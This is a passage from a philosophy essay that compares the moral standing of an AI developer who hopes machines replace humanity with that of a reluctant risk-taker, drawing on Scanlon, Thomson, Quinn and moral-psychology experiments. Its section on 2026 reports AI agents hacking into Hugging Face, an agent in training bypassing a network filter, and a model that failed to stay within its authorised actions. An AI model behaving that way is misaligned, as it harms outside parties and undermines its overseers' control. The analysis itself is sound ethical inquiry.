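The inspector makes the two projects equally dangerous by leaving the developers no say in whether to stop. Without her, it is much harder to describe two long projects that differ only in aim. An aim normally guides the thousands of decisions involved in training a system, about what to test, whom to hire and which odd results to investigate. If the successionist's hope for replacement never affected any of these decisions, and never would have, then replacement was not what he was working for.

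We can still match the two without an inspector by giving the developer who wants to replace humanity another reason to stop at every warning. He might fear prison, or he might think that a system that deceives its makers would be a poor successor to humanity. He would then stop the same 80% of dangerous runs as the reluctant risk-taker, and hope to succeed through the 20% that give no warning. His conduct would match hers for as long as that reason lasted. He would still be acting in order to replace humanity, since he would have no reason to start a run that he knew was safe.

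These suppositions are strange but coherent, which is enough to ask whether his aim matters in itself. Suppose now that the developers no longer match, because the successionist would ignore a warning, but no warning appears. The two developers make the same decisions throughout. His run still put people in more danger, because he would have let it continue if the alarm had sounded. His aim helps to explain that danger, and the people he endangered can complain about the danger.

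Someone might reply that this division is artificial, and that trying to replace humanity and trying to cure diseases are different activities. Holton made a similar point about murder. Lillehammer notes that Scanlon accepts that intention is essential to some acts but offers no theory of how to tell one act from another. The reply is more attractive for a long project than for a single shot. Over several months, a person's aim shows in what he looks for and what he lets pass, and calling all of it "building a system" leaves out a good deal.

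Most of what it leaves out is conduct, though. If the successionist looks away from bad results, hires careless people or lets a frightening run finish, Scanlon can count each of these against him. If he does none of these things and wouldn't have done them, the only difference left is that he is trying to replace humanity and she isn't. We started by asking whether that difference makes his project impermissible, and extending the project over months doesn't answer the question.

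In 1985 Thomson thought that what the surgeon in her example did to his five patients would be especially bad if he had poisoned them for money, but that judging which of two acts is worse isn't enough by itself to determine which he may do. On that view, the successionist's project could be worse than the reluctant risk-taker's even if both are permissible or both are impermissible.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

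If most people who run AI companies fear replacement, we would expect them to stop at least some of the time when something goes wrong. They had several occasions to stop in 2026, although the warnings were about systems that broke into computers or exceeded their instructions, not systems about to replace anyone.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Then, on 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause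 covering its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead connected the pause with earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Anthropic had also halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

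All this fits the prediction about reluctant risk-takers, but it would also fit a company run by a cautious successionist. A senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI's September pause, and by the end of that month the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. A firm that keeps training a system after the system has attacked outsiders risks lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its customers. A developer who wanted machines to replace us would also have to worry about these risks, because they could put him out of business before that happened.

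Some made-up figures show how little a pause can reveal. Suppose that one developer in twenty is a successionist. After a serious warning, 80% of the other developers would stop, and 60% of the successionists would stop because they fear the authorities. If a developer stops, the chance that he is a successionist falls from 5% to about 4%. If he continues, it rises to about 10%, so about nine in ten of those who continue would still be people who hope that nothing terrible happens.

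Competition can explain why a developer continues, just as the law can explain why one stops. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed that pledge and said that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reluctant risk-taker could make the same change if she thought that a less careful rival would take her place. She might be wrong about that, or too ready to believe it, and still fear being replaced.

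The old pledge let outsiders predict what the company would do without guessing at anyone's motives. Under the new policy, the prediction depends partly on how close the competition is, whatever the people in charge want. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who saw a warning could report it even if the managers preferred to ignore it, but unlike the inspector who holds the switch, she couldn't end the run unless the company or the law gave her that power.

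## How far each developer is to blame

An outside evaluator can report a dangerous run without judging the person who started it. People deciding whether to work with him or believe what he tells them do need to judge him, but they can do so without first settling the dispute about permissibility. If the benefits justify a risk of at most 1%, both developers act wrongly when the risk is 10%, and on Scanlon's view both are permitted to build when it is 0.1%. In either case, one may deserve more blame than the other.

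### What an act means

Scanlon treats blame as a response to an act's meaning, not to its permissibility. He defines that meaning as the significance, for the agent and for other people, of the agent's willingness to do the act for the reasons the agent had.

Lillehammer illustrates the difference with a Mafioso who occasionally pays for his meal because he feels like showing off. He owes the money, so paying is permissible, but he does it without any thought or respect for his host. Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019) recounts a milder example of Scanlon's, of someone who phones his ailing grandfather only to stop his mother nagging him. He should call in a better spirit, but his motive doesn't mean he should hang up.

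Wołk says instead that an act's meaning depends on what it reasonably conveys to others, not on what the agent intended. On that reading, if a successionist hid his aim perfectly, his act would have the same meaning as the reluctant risk-taker's. But in a passage that Wołk quotes, Scanlon says that meaning obviously depends on the agent's reasons. On Scanlon's view, people who learned of the successionist's aim years later would be discovering what his act had meant all along.

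*Moral Dimensions*, as quoted in *Personal relationships and blame* (2018), also defines blame. An act is blameworthy if it reveals attitudes that damage the relations other people can have with the agent. Blaming the agent means judging that he has revealed such attitudes and seeing one's own relationship with him as changed accordingly.

Blame of this kind doesn't require anger or punishment. A woman who learns that a friend has lied to her may just stop confiding in him. Lillehammer notes that Scanlon thinks such a change can be reasonable even if the friend could not have acted otherwise. So the successionist couldn't escape blame by showing that his upbringing made him want what he wants.

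The account fits friends better than strangers. A farmer who has never met either developer has no friendship to revise, but she does assume, for example, that strangers don't want her dead and won't endanger her for something trivial. She can stop assuming these things about a particular developer. It is less clear what she could change in her relations with a developer who had died, although people often blame the dead.

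### What their reasons show

The successionist counts the farmer's removal as a reason to build the system. If the farmer finds out, she has to think of him as someone who gains from her loss. She can't negotiate a safer project with him, because the danger is what attracts him to it. She can only treat him as an enemy, for instance by threatening him with prison.

The reluctant risk-taker wants the farmer to survive, but not enough. If the benefits justify at most a 1% risk and she accepts 10% for them, she gives the lives at stake at most a tenth of the weight they deserve. That is a serious fault, but the farmer can still appeal to her concern, since she will gladly add an easy safeguard if someone points it out. The successionist gives those lives negative weight, because he counts their loss as a gain. A developer who builds for money and doesn't care whether people survive falls between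 the two, because he gives their lives no weight.

One could also argue that the reluctant risk-taker is more to blame. She believes that humanity's replacement would be terrible, yet she risks it for medicines and wealth that she would rank far below humanity's survival. The successionist has persuaded himself that replacement would be good, so he sees little reason to stop. People often judge someone more harshly for knowingly doing wrong than for doing the same thing by mistake.

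But a developer can know that an outcome would be terrible without knowing that the gamble is wrong. Every driver thinks a fatal crash would be terrible. If the reluctant risk-taker honestly believes that the cures are worth a 10% risk, she isn't acting against her conscience, though she is wrong about how much danger other people should have to bear.

A different developer might believe that the gamble is wrong and take it anyway. Wołk discusses Scanlon's example of someone who decides before a party that the pleasures of drinking don't justify more than two glasses of wine, then drinks more at the party for those same pleasures, without having changed his mind. A developer who decides that she can't defend a risk above 1%, then launches at 10% because a rival is ahead, fails in the same way with much more at stake. People can reasonably blame her, but she recognises what she owes them,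 so they have some hope of holding her to it.

Knowing better doesn't always make a person more to blame. If it did, the successionist could make himself less blameworthy by caring less about people. In the matched pair, the reluctant risk-taker's concern for the people she endangers counts in her favour, even though it isn't strong enough to stop her.

### Sincere belief in a worthy successor

A successionist may protest that he wishes nobody harm. He thinks a worthy successor would be so much better than humanity that people ought to want to make way for it.

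Whether this excuses him depends on what excuses do. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* draws on the philosopher Michael McKenna, who thinks excuses show that someone acted with a better quality of will than it seemed, which roughly means more regard for morality and other people. If a woman hits you because she tripped, she hasn't shown any disregard for you. Some false beliefs excuse people in a similar way. A developer who reasonably believed that everybody would be free to refuse replacement would show no contempt for people who wanted to refuse, but he wouldn't be aiming at replacement as defined here.

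The successionist in the matched pair makes no mistake of that kind. He knows that people have not agreed and may die. He believes that replacing them would be worth it, and that belief is part of why they blame him. It shows that he doesn't hate them, but also that he thinks he is entitled to decide the future of eight billion people by his own view of what is valuable. Learning that he was sincere would give the farmer no more reason to trust him.

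The believer's sincerity makes him better than a mercenary who takes money to bring about humanity's replacement. The mercenary also aims at replacement, as a means to his fee, and he values humanity less than the fee. The believer may be more dangerous, since a bigger fee could persuade the mercenary to stop, but the matched pair leaves out differences in danger.

It also matters how he came to believe this. Markoč's pilot learned from childhood that killing the enemy's children is a worthy goal, and has no time to rethink it. An adult who works in AI research has had years to hear objections. If he has discussed the idea only with people who agree with him, anyone, including the members of that group, can blame them for that too. If he has listened to the objections carefully and still thinks he needs nobody's consent, he isn't guilty of neglect, but his attitude towards the people he would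 replace is no better.

The reluctant risk-taker may be just as sincere when she says that the cures justify a 10% risk. If a sincere belief about what is valuable were an excuse, it would also excuse her and most people who have done terrible things for a cause.

### Wanting the deaths and needing them

The successionist wants replacement for its own sake, whereas a terror bomber needs civilian deaths to win a war. It is much less obvious that this makes him a worse person than a tactical bomber who kills as many. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, used such pilots to question the distinction between means and side effects. According to McMahan, in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Bennett argued that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *appear* dead long enough to make the enemy surrender, and would lose nothing if they stood up unhurt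 a week later.

The tactical bomber would also be glad to hear that everyone in the hospital had survived. Both pilots are willing to cause the same deaths for the same victory, and neither wants the deaths for their own sake. Bennett's argument therefore gives us reason to doubt that using a death as a means shows worse character than accepting it as a side effect.

*Intention, Character, and Double Effect* defends the opposite view. A terror bomber, who uses deaths to demoralise the enemy, has an internal relation to those deaths, while a pilot who bombs a weapons factory has only an external relation to the deaths he causes. If both said that they might be causing deaths but weren't trying to kill anyone, only the factory bomber would be telling the truth. Bennett could reply that even the terror bomber is only trying to make people look dead, but that is hard to accept from someone dropping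 real bombs on them. A man who spends a war trying to kill civilians may well become more callous than one who tries to destroy factories. But the paper acknowledges that the factory bomber may also treat people unjustly and develop bad traits.

*The Doctrine of Double Effect*, which borrows Bennett's example, separates judging a person's character from judging his action. The terror bomber's impermissible action counts against him, even if he regrets the killings. But a tactical bomber who enjoys the thought of the dying patients seems a worse man than a terror bomber who can't sleep afterwards. What each pilot wants for its own sake seems to reveal more about him than whether the deaths are part of his plan.

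Bennett's argument doesn't help the successionist, who would have failed if people only appeared to have lost control of the world. He is like Thomson's vengeful doctor, who would feel cheated if her patient recovered. We condemn her because the patient's death is what she ultimately wants, an aim not shared by a doctor who saw death only as the way to end the patient's pain. On Scanlon's account of blame, the vengeful doctor's aim gives her other patients a good reason to find another doctor, even if it is permissible for her to give the injection.

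Lillehammer thinks such aims can also affect permissibility. He imagines a pilot who kills civilians simply to exterminate them. Someone could hold that terror bombing and strategic bombing are equally permissible and still condemn this pilot, so refuting the distinction between means and side effects would not be enough to defend him. Lillehammer also imagines a colleague who slanders you out of pure malice. Her malice changes the relationship you should have with her, as Scanlon would say, but Lillehammer thinks malicious slander is also a distinctive kind of wrong. However, slandering you to win a contract would be wrong too, so the malice may only make a wrong act worse.

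### Whether his wrong is graver than hers

At a 10% risk, both developers act impermissibly, but the successionist's act could still be a more serious wrong, just as murder is more serious than breaking a promise. This matters for more than blame, because people have stronger reason to prevent a more serious wrong, and whoever commits it owes more to the people they wronged.

Thomson's remark about the surgeon who poisoned his patients for money suggests that an aim can make an act worse. But she later held that intention matters morally only through its bearing on fault. On that view, anything worse about the successionist is a matter of fault.

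Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency offers one explanation of how the wrong itself could be graver. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his view, agency is direct when people come to harm partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something so that their involvement will serve his purpose, and indirect otherwise. Quinn thinks direct agency is harder to justify, so an unjustified act of this kind seems to fall further short of being justified. Suppose the benefits justify a 1% risk if the harm is a side effect, but only a 0.5% risk if someone aims at it. A 10% risk is then ten times the reluctant risk-taker's limit and twenty times the successionist's.

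Quinn's objection to treating victims as available fits the successionist badly. A terror bomber needs the civilians to be there, because bombing an empty town wouldn't frighten anyone, but the successionist has no use for people and sees them as being in the way. Seeing people that way may be just as offensive as treating them as available, or more so, but a defender of Quinn would have to argue for that separately.

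In the essay that Pomona College discusses, Scanlon says that intention is relevant to an action's moral goodness as distinct from its permissibility. Lillehammer expects him to say, similarly, that a speaker's aim to humiliate may make a remark worse without explaining why it is impermissible. Scanlon could then agree with Quinn that the successionist's act is worse than the reluctant risk-taker's, but they would still disagree about whether the people at risk have a greater complaint against the successionist.

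Our harsher reaction to the successionist doesn't show that the successionist's wrong is graver because, as *What Is an Excuse* (2018) observes, some people seem more to blame than others for similar wrongs. To find out whether it is graver, we can imagine a case in which neither developer is to blame. In Thomson's example, a villain injects a truck driver with a drug that makes the driver temporarily crazy. We can imagine that the villain injects both developers too. The drug gives one an overwhelming wish for machines to replace humanity and leaves the other unable to take a 10% risk seriously, and both launch their systems.

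If an aim makes a wrong graver in itself, people should have a greater complaint against the developer who wanted them gone. It is hard to see what that complaint would be, since a drug produced his wish and his system is no more dangerous than the other developer's. Someone who believes in a stronger right against intended harm can answer that people keep this right even when a drug produced the developer's aim, just as you keep your right not to be run over by a drugged driver. This answer is consistent, but much of the appeal of calling the successionist's wrong graver comes from his contempt for the people he endangers, and in this version the contempt isn't really his.

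### How people judge wrongness and blame

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people separate these judgments. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men who drive home drunk from the same bar and skid on a snowy road. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter two and a half to fifteen years in prison, even though their actions seem equally wrong.

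In Cushman's first two experiments, 640 visitors to a website each judged eight short stories. One was about Jenny, who is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied three factors in every combination: whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will burn it or thinks the weld is harmless, and whether the metal burns the hand or the partner happens to let go in time. A separate group of 160 people made each kind of judgment. The table shows how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained.

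| Judgment | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The agent's aim explained less of the variation in people's answers about blame than in their answers about permissibility, partly because the outcome explained so much of the variation in blame. If people thought that aims affect only blame, the agent's aim should have explained more of the variation in blame. The figures don't suggest that people ignore an agent's aim when they judge what is permissible.

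The agent's beliefs affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility about three times as much as her desires did. Cushman finds this intuitive. If you serve a guest a cake that you believe is poisonous, you act wrongly even if you don't want to harm him. If you hope the cake is poisonous but don't at all believe it is, you do nothing wrong. The reluctant risk-taker is like a host who knows there is a one-in-ten chance of poison and serves the cake because it is delicious. Both developers have the same beliefs about the danger, so the factor that most affects ordinary judgments counts equally against them.

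The experiment is less informative about justified risks. When Jenny knows that she will burn her partner and doesn't want to, she still does it for the sake of a weld, which hardly justifies an injury. So the results suggest that people would judge the successionist's act more harshly than the reluctant risk-taker's at 10%, but not that they would forbid only the successionist to build the 0.1% system. Cushman also varied what the agent wanted, not why she acted, so Jenny could want to burn her partner and still be welding only to finish the sculpture. And people rated permissibility on a seven-point scale from permissible to forbidden, so some may have used it to rate how bad the act was.

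Later research supports the importance of mental states more than it supports the contrast between wrongness and blame. In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, Gaboriaud, Gautheron and colleagues (2024) recruited 145 psychology students in France and used 64 stories. Unlike Cushman, they asked the same people about both wrongness and blame. They again found that intent, outcome and causation affected people's judgments, but saw no clear difference between wrongness and blame in how much intent and outcome mattered. They varied intent only by changing what the agent believed, so they didn't test the effect of what he wanted. They designed the study to detect moderate differences between the two kinds of judgment, and could have missed small ones.

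How researchers ask the questions also affects how much outcomes matter. In the experiments in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, outcomes affected judgments of wrongness least. They affected blame about half as much when the same people judged both the lucky and the unlucky agent, but punishment depended on the outcome either way. Comparing the two cases therefore seems to reduce the extra blame people assign for bad luck.

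Outcomes matter here because each developer has a 90% chance of replacing nobody. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude in their research review, *Mental states*, that wrongness depends largely on mental states, while blame and punishment also depend on what happens. They report that people judge a failed attempt to harm someone to be as wrong as a successful one. So if both systems only cured diseases, people might still think the successionist had acted as wrongly as if he had succeeded, but blame him less.

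Participants in Cushman's third experiment assigned less blame to someone who tried and failed to cause harm when the harm happened in some other way than when it didn't happen at all. In one version, Jenny's partner escapes her weld but picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. If the same pattern held for AI, people would blame a failed successionist less if a competitor's system then disempowered everyone than if humanity carried on as before. There is no obvious moral reason for that difference, so ordinary judgments of blame aren't a safe guide to how much blame is fitting.

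People can judge an act separately from the person who does it. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study by Uhlmann and others in which participants thought badly of the character of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they judged the act itself to be right. But a bad motive can also change what people think happened. Alicke asked about a driver who caused an accident while speeding home to hide either an anniversary gift or cocaine. People attributed worse mental states, such as recklessness, to the driver hiding cocaine, although the accident was the same. Readers of the matched pair may likewise suspect that the successionist was more careless, even though the description rules this out.

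People's sympathies also affect how much they blame. Kupfer and colleagues report that strong American partisans softened their blame less on learning that a violation was accidental or had a good reason if the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. Someone who already dislikes AI companies may similarly give too little weight to a real developer's fears about replacement.

Ordinary people may not describe the two developers' intentions as philosophers do. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects affects moral judgment mainly by changing which results people think an agent intended. But according to Kupfer and colleagues, people in Joshua Knobe's studies called a side effect intentional if it harmed the environment and unintentional if it helped. If the reluctant risk-taker's system replaced humanity, many people might say that she had done it intentionally.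 They would be right in Scanlon's wide sense of "intentionally", but they might also wrongly conclude that she shared the successionist's aim.

None of this refutes Thomson or Scanlon, because neither claims that people already separate permissibility from blame in the way they recommend. We would expect figures like Cushman's if people confuse the two, as Scanlon thinks. But we would expect much the same figures if aims did affect permissibility and people were right to consider them.

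The figures do make it riskier to rely on shared moral judgments. If people's views of hospital staff affect what they think the staff may do, the shared judgment about withheld medicine from which Scanlon begins may also be unreliable. He can reply that people make the same judgment when the doctor is merely lazy. A good experiment on the two developers would need a similar check. It would describe a risk that the benefits clearly justify, then ask people separately what each developer may do and what they think of that developer. Markoč's surveys about the punitive bomber come closest to this.
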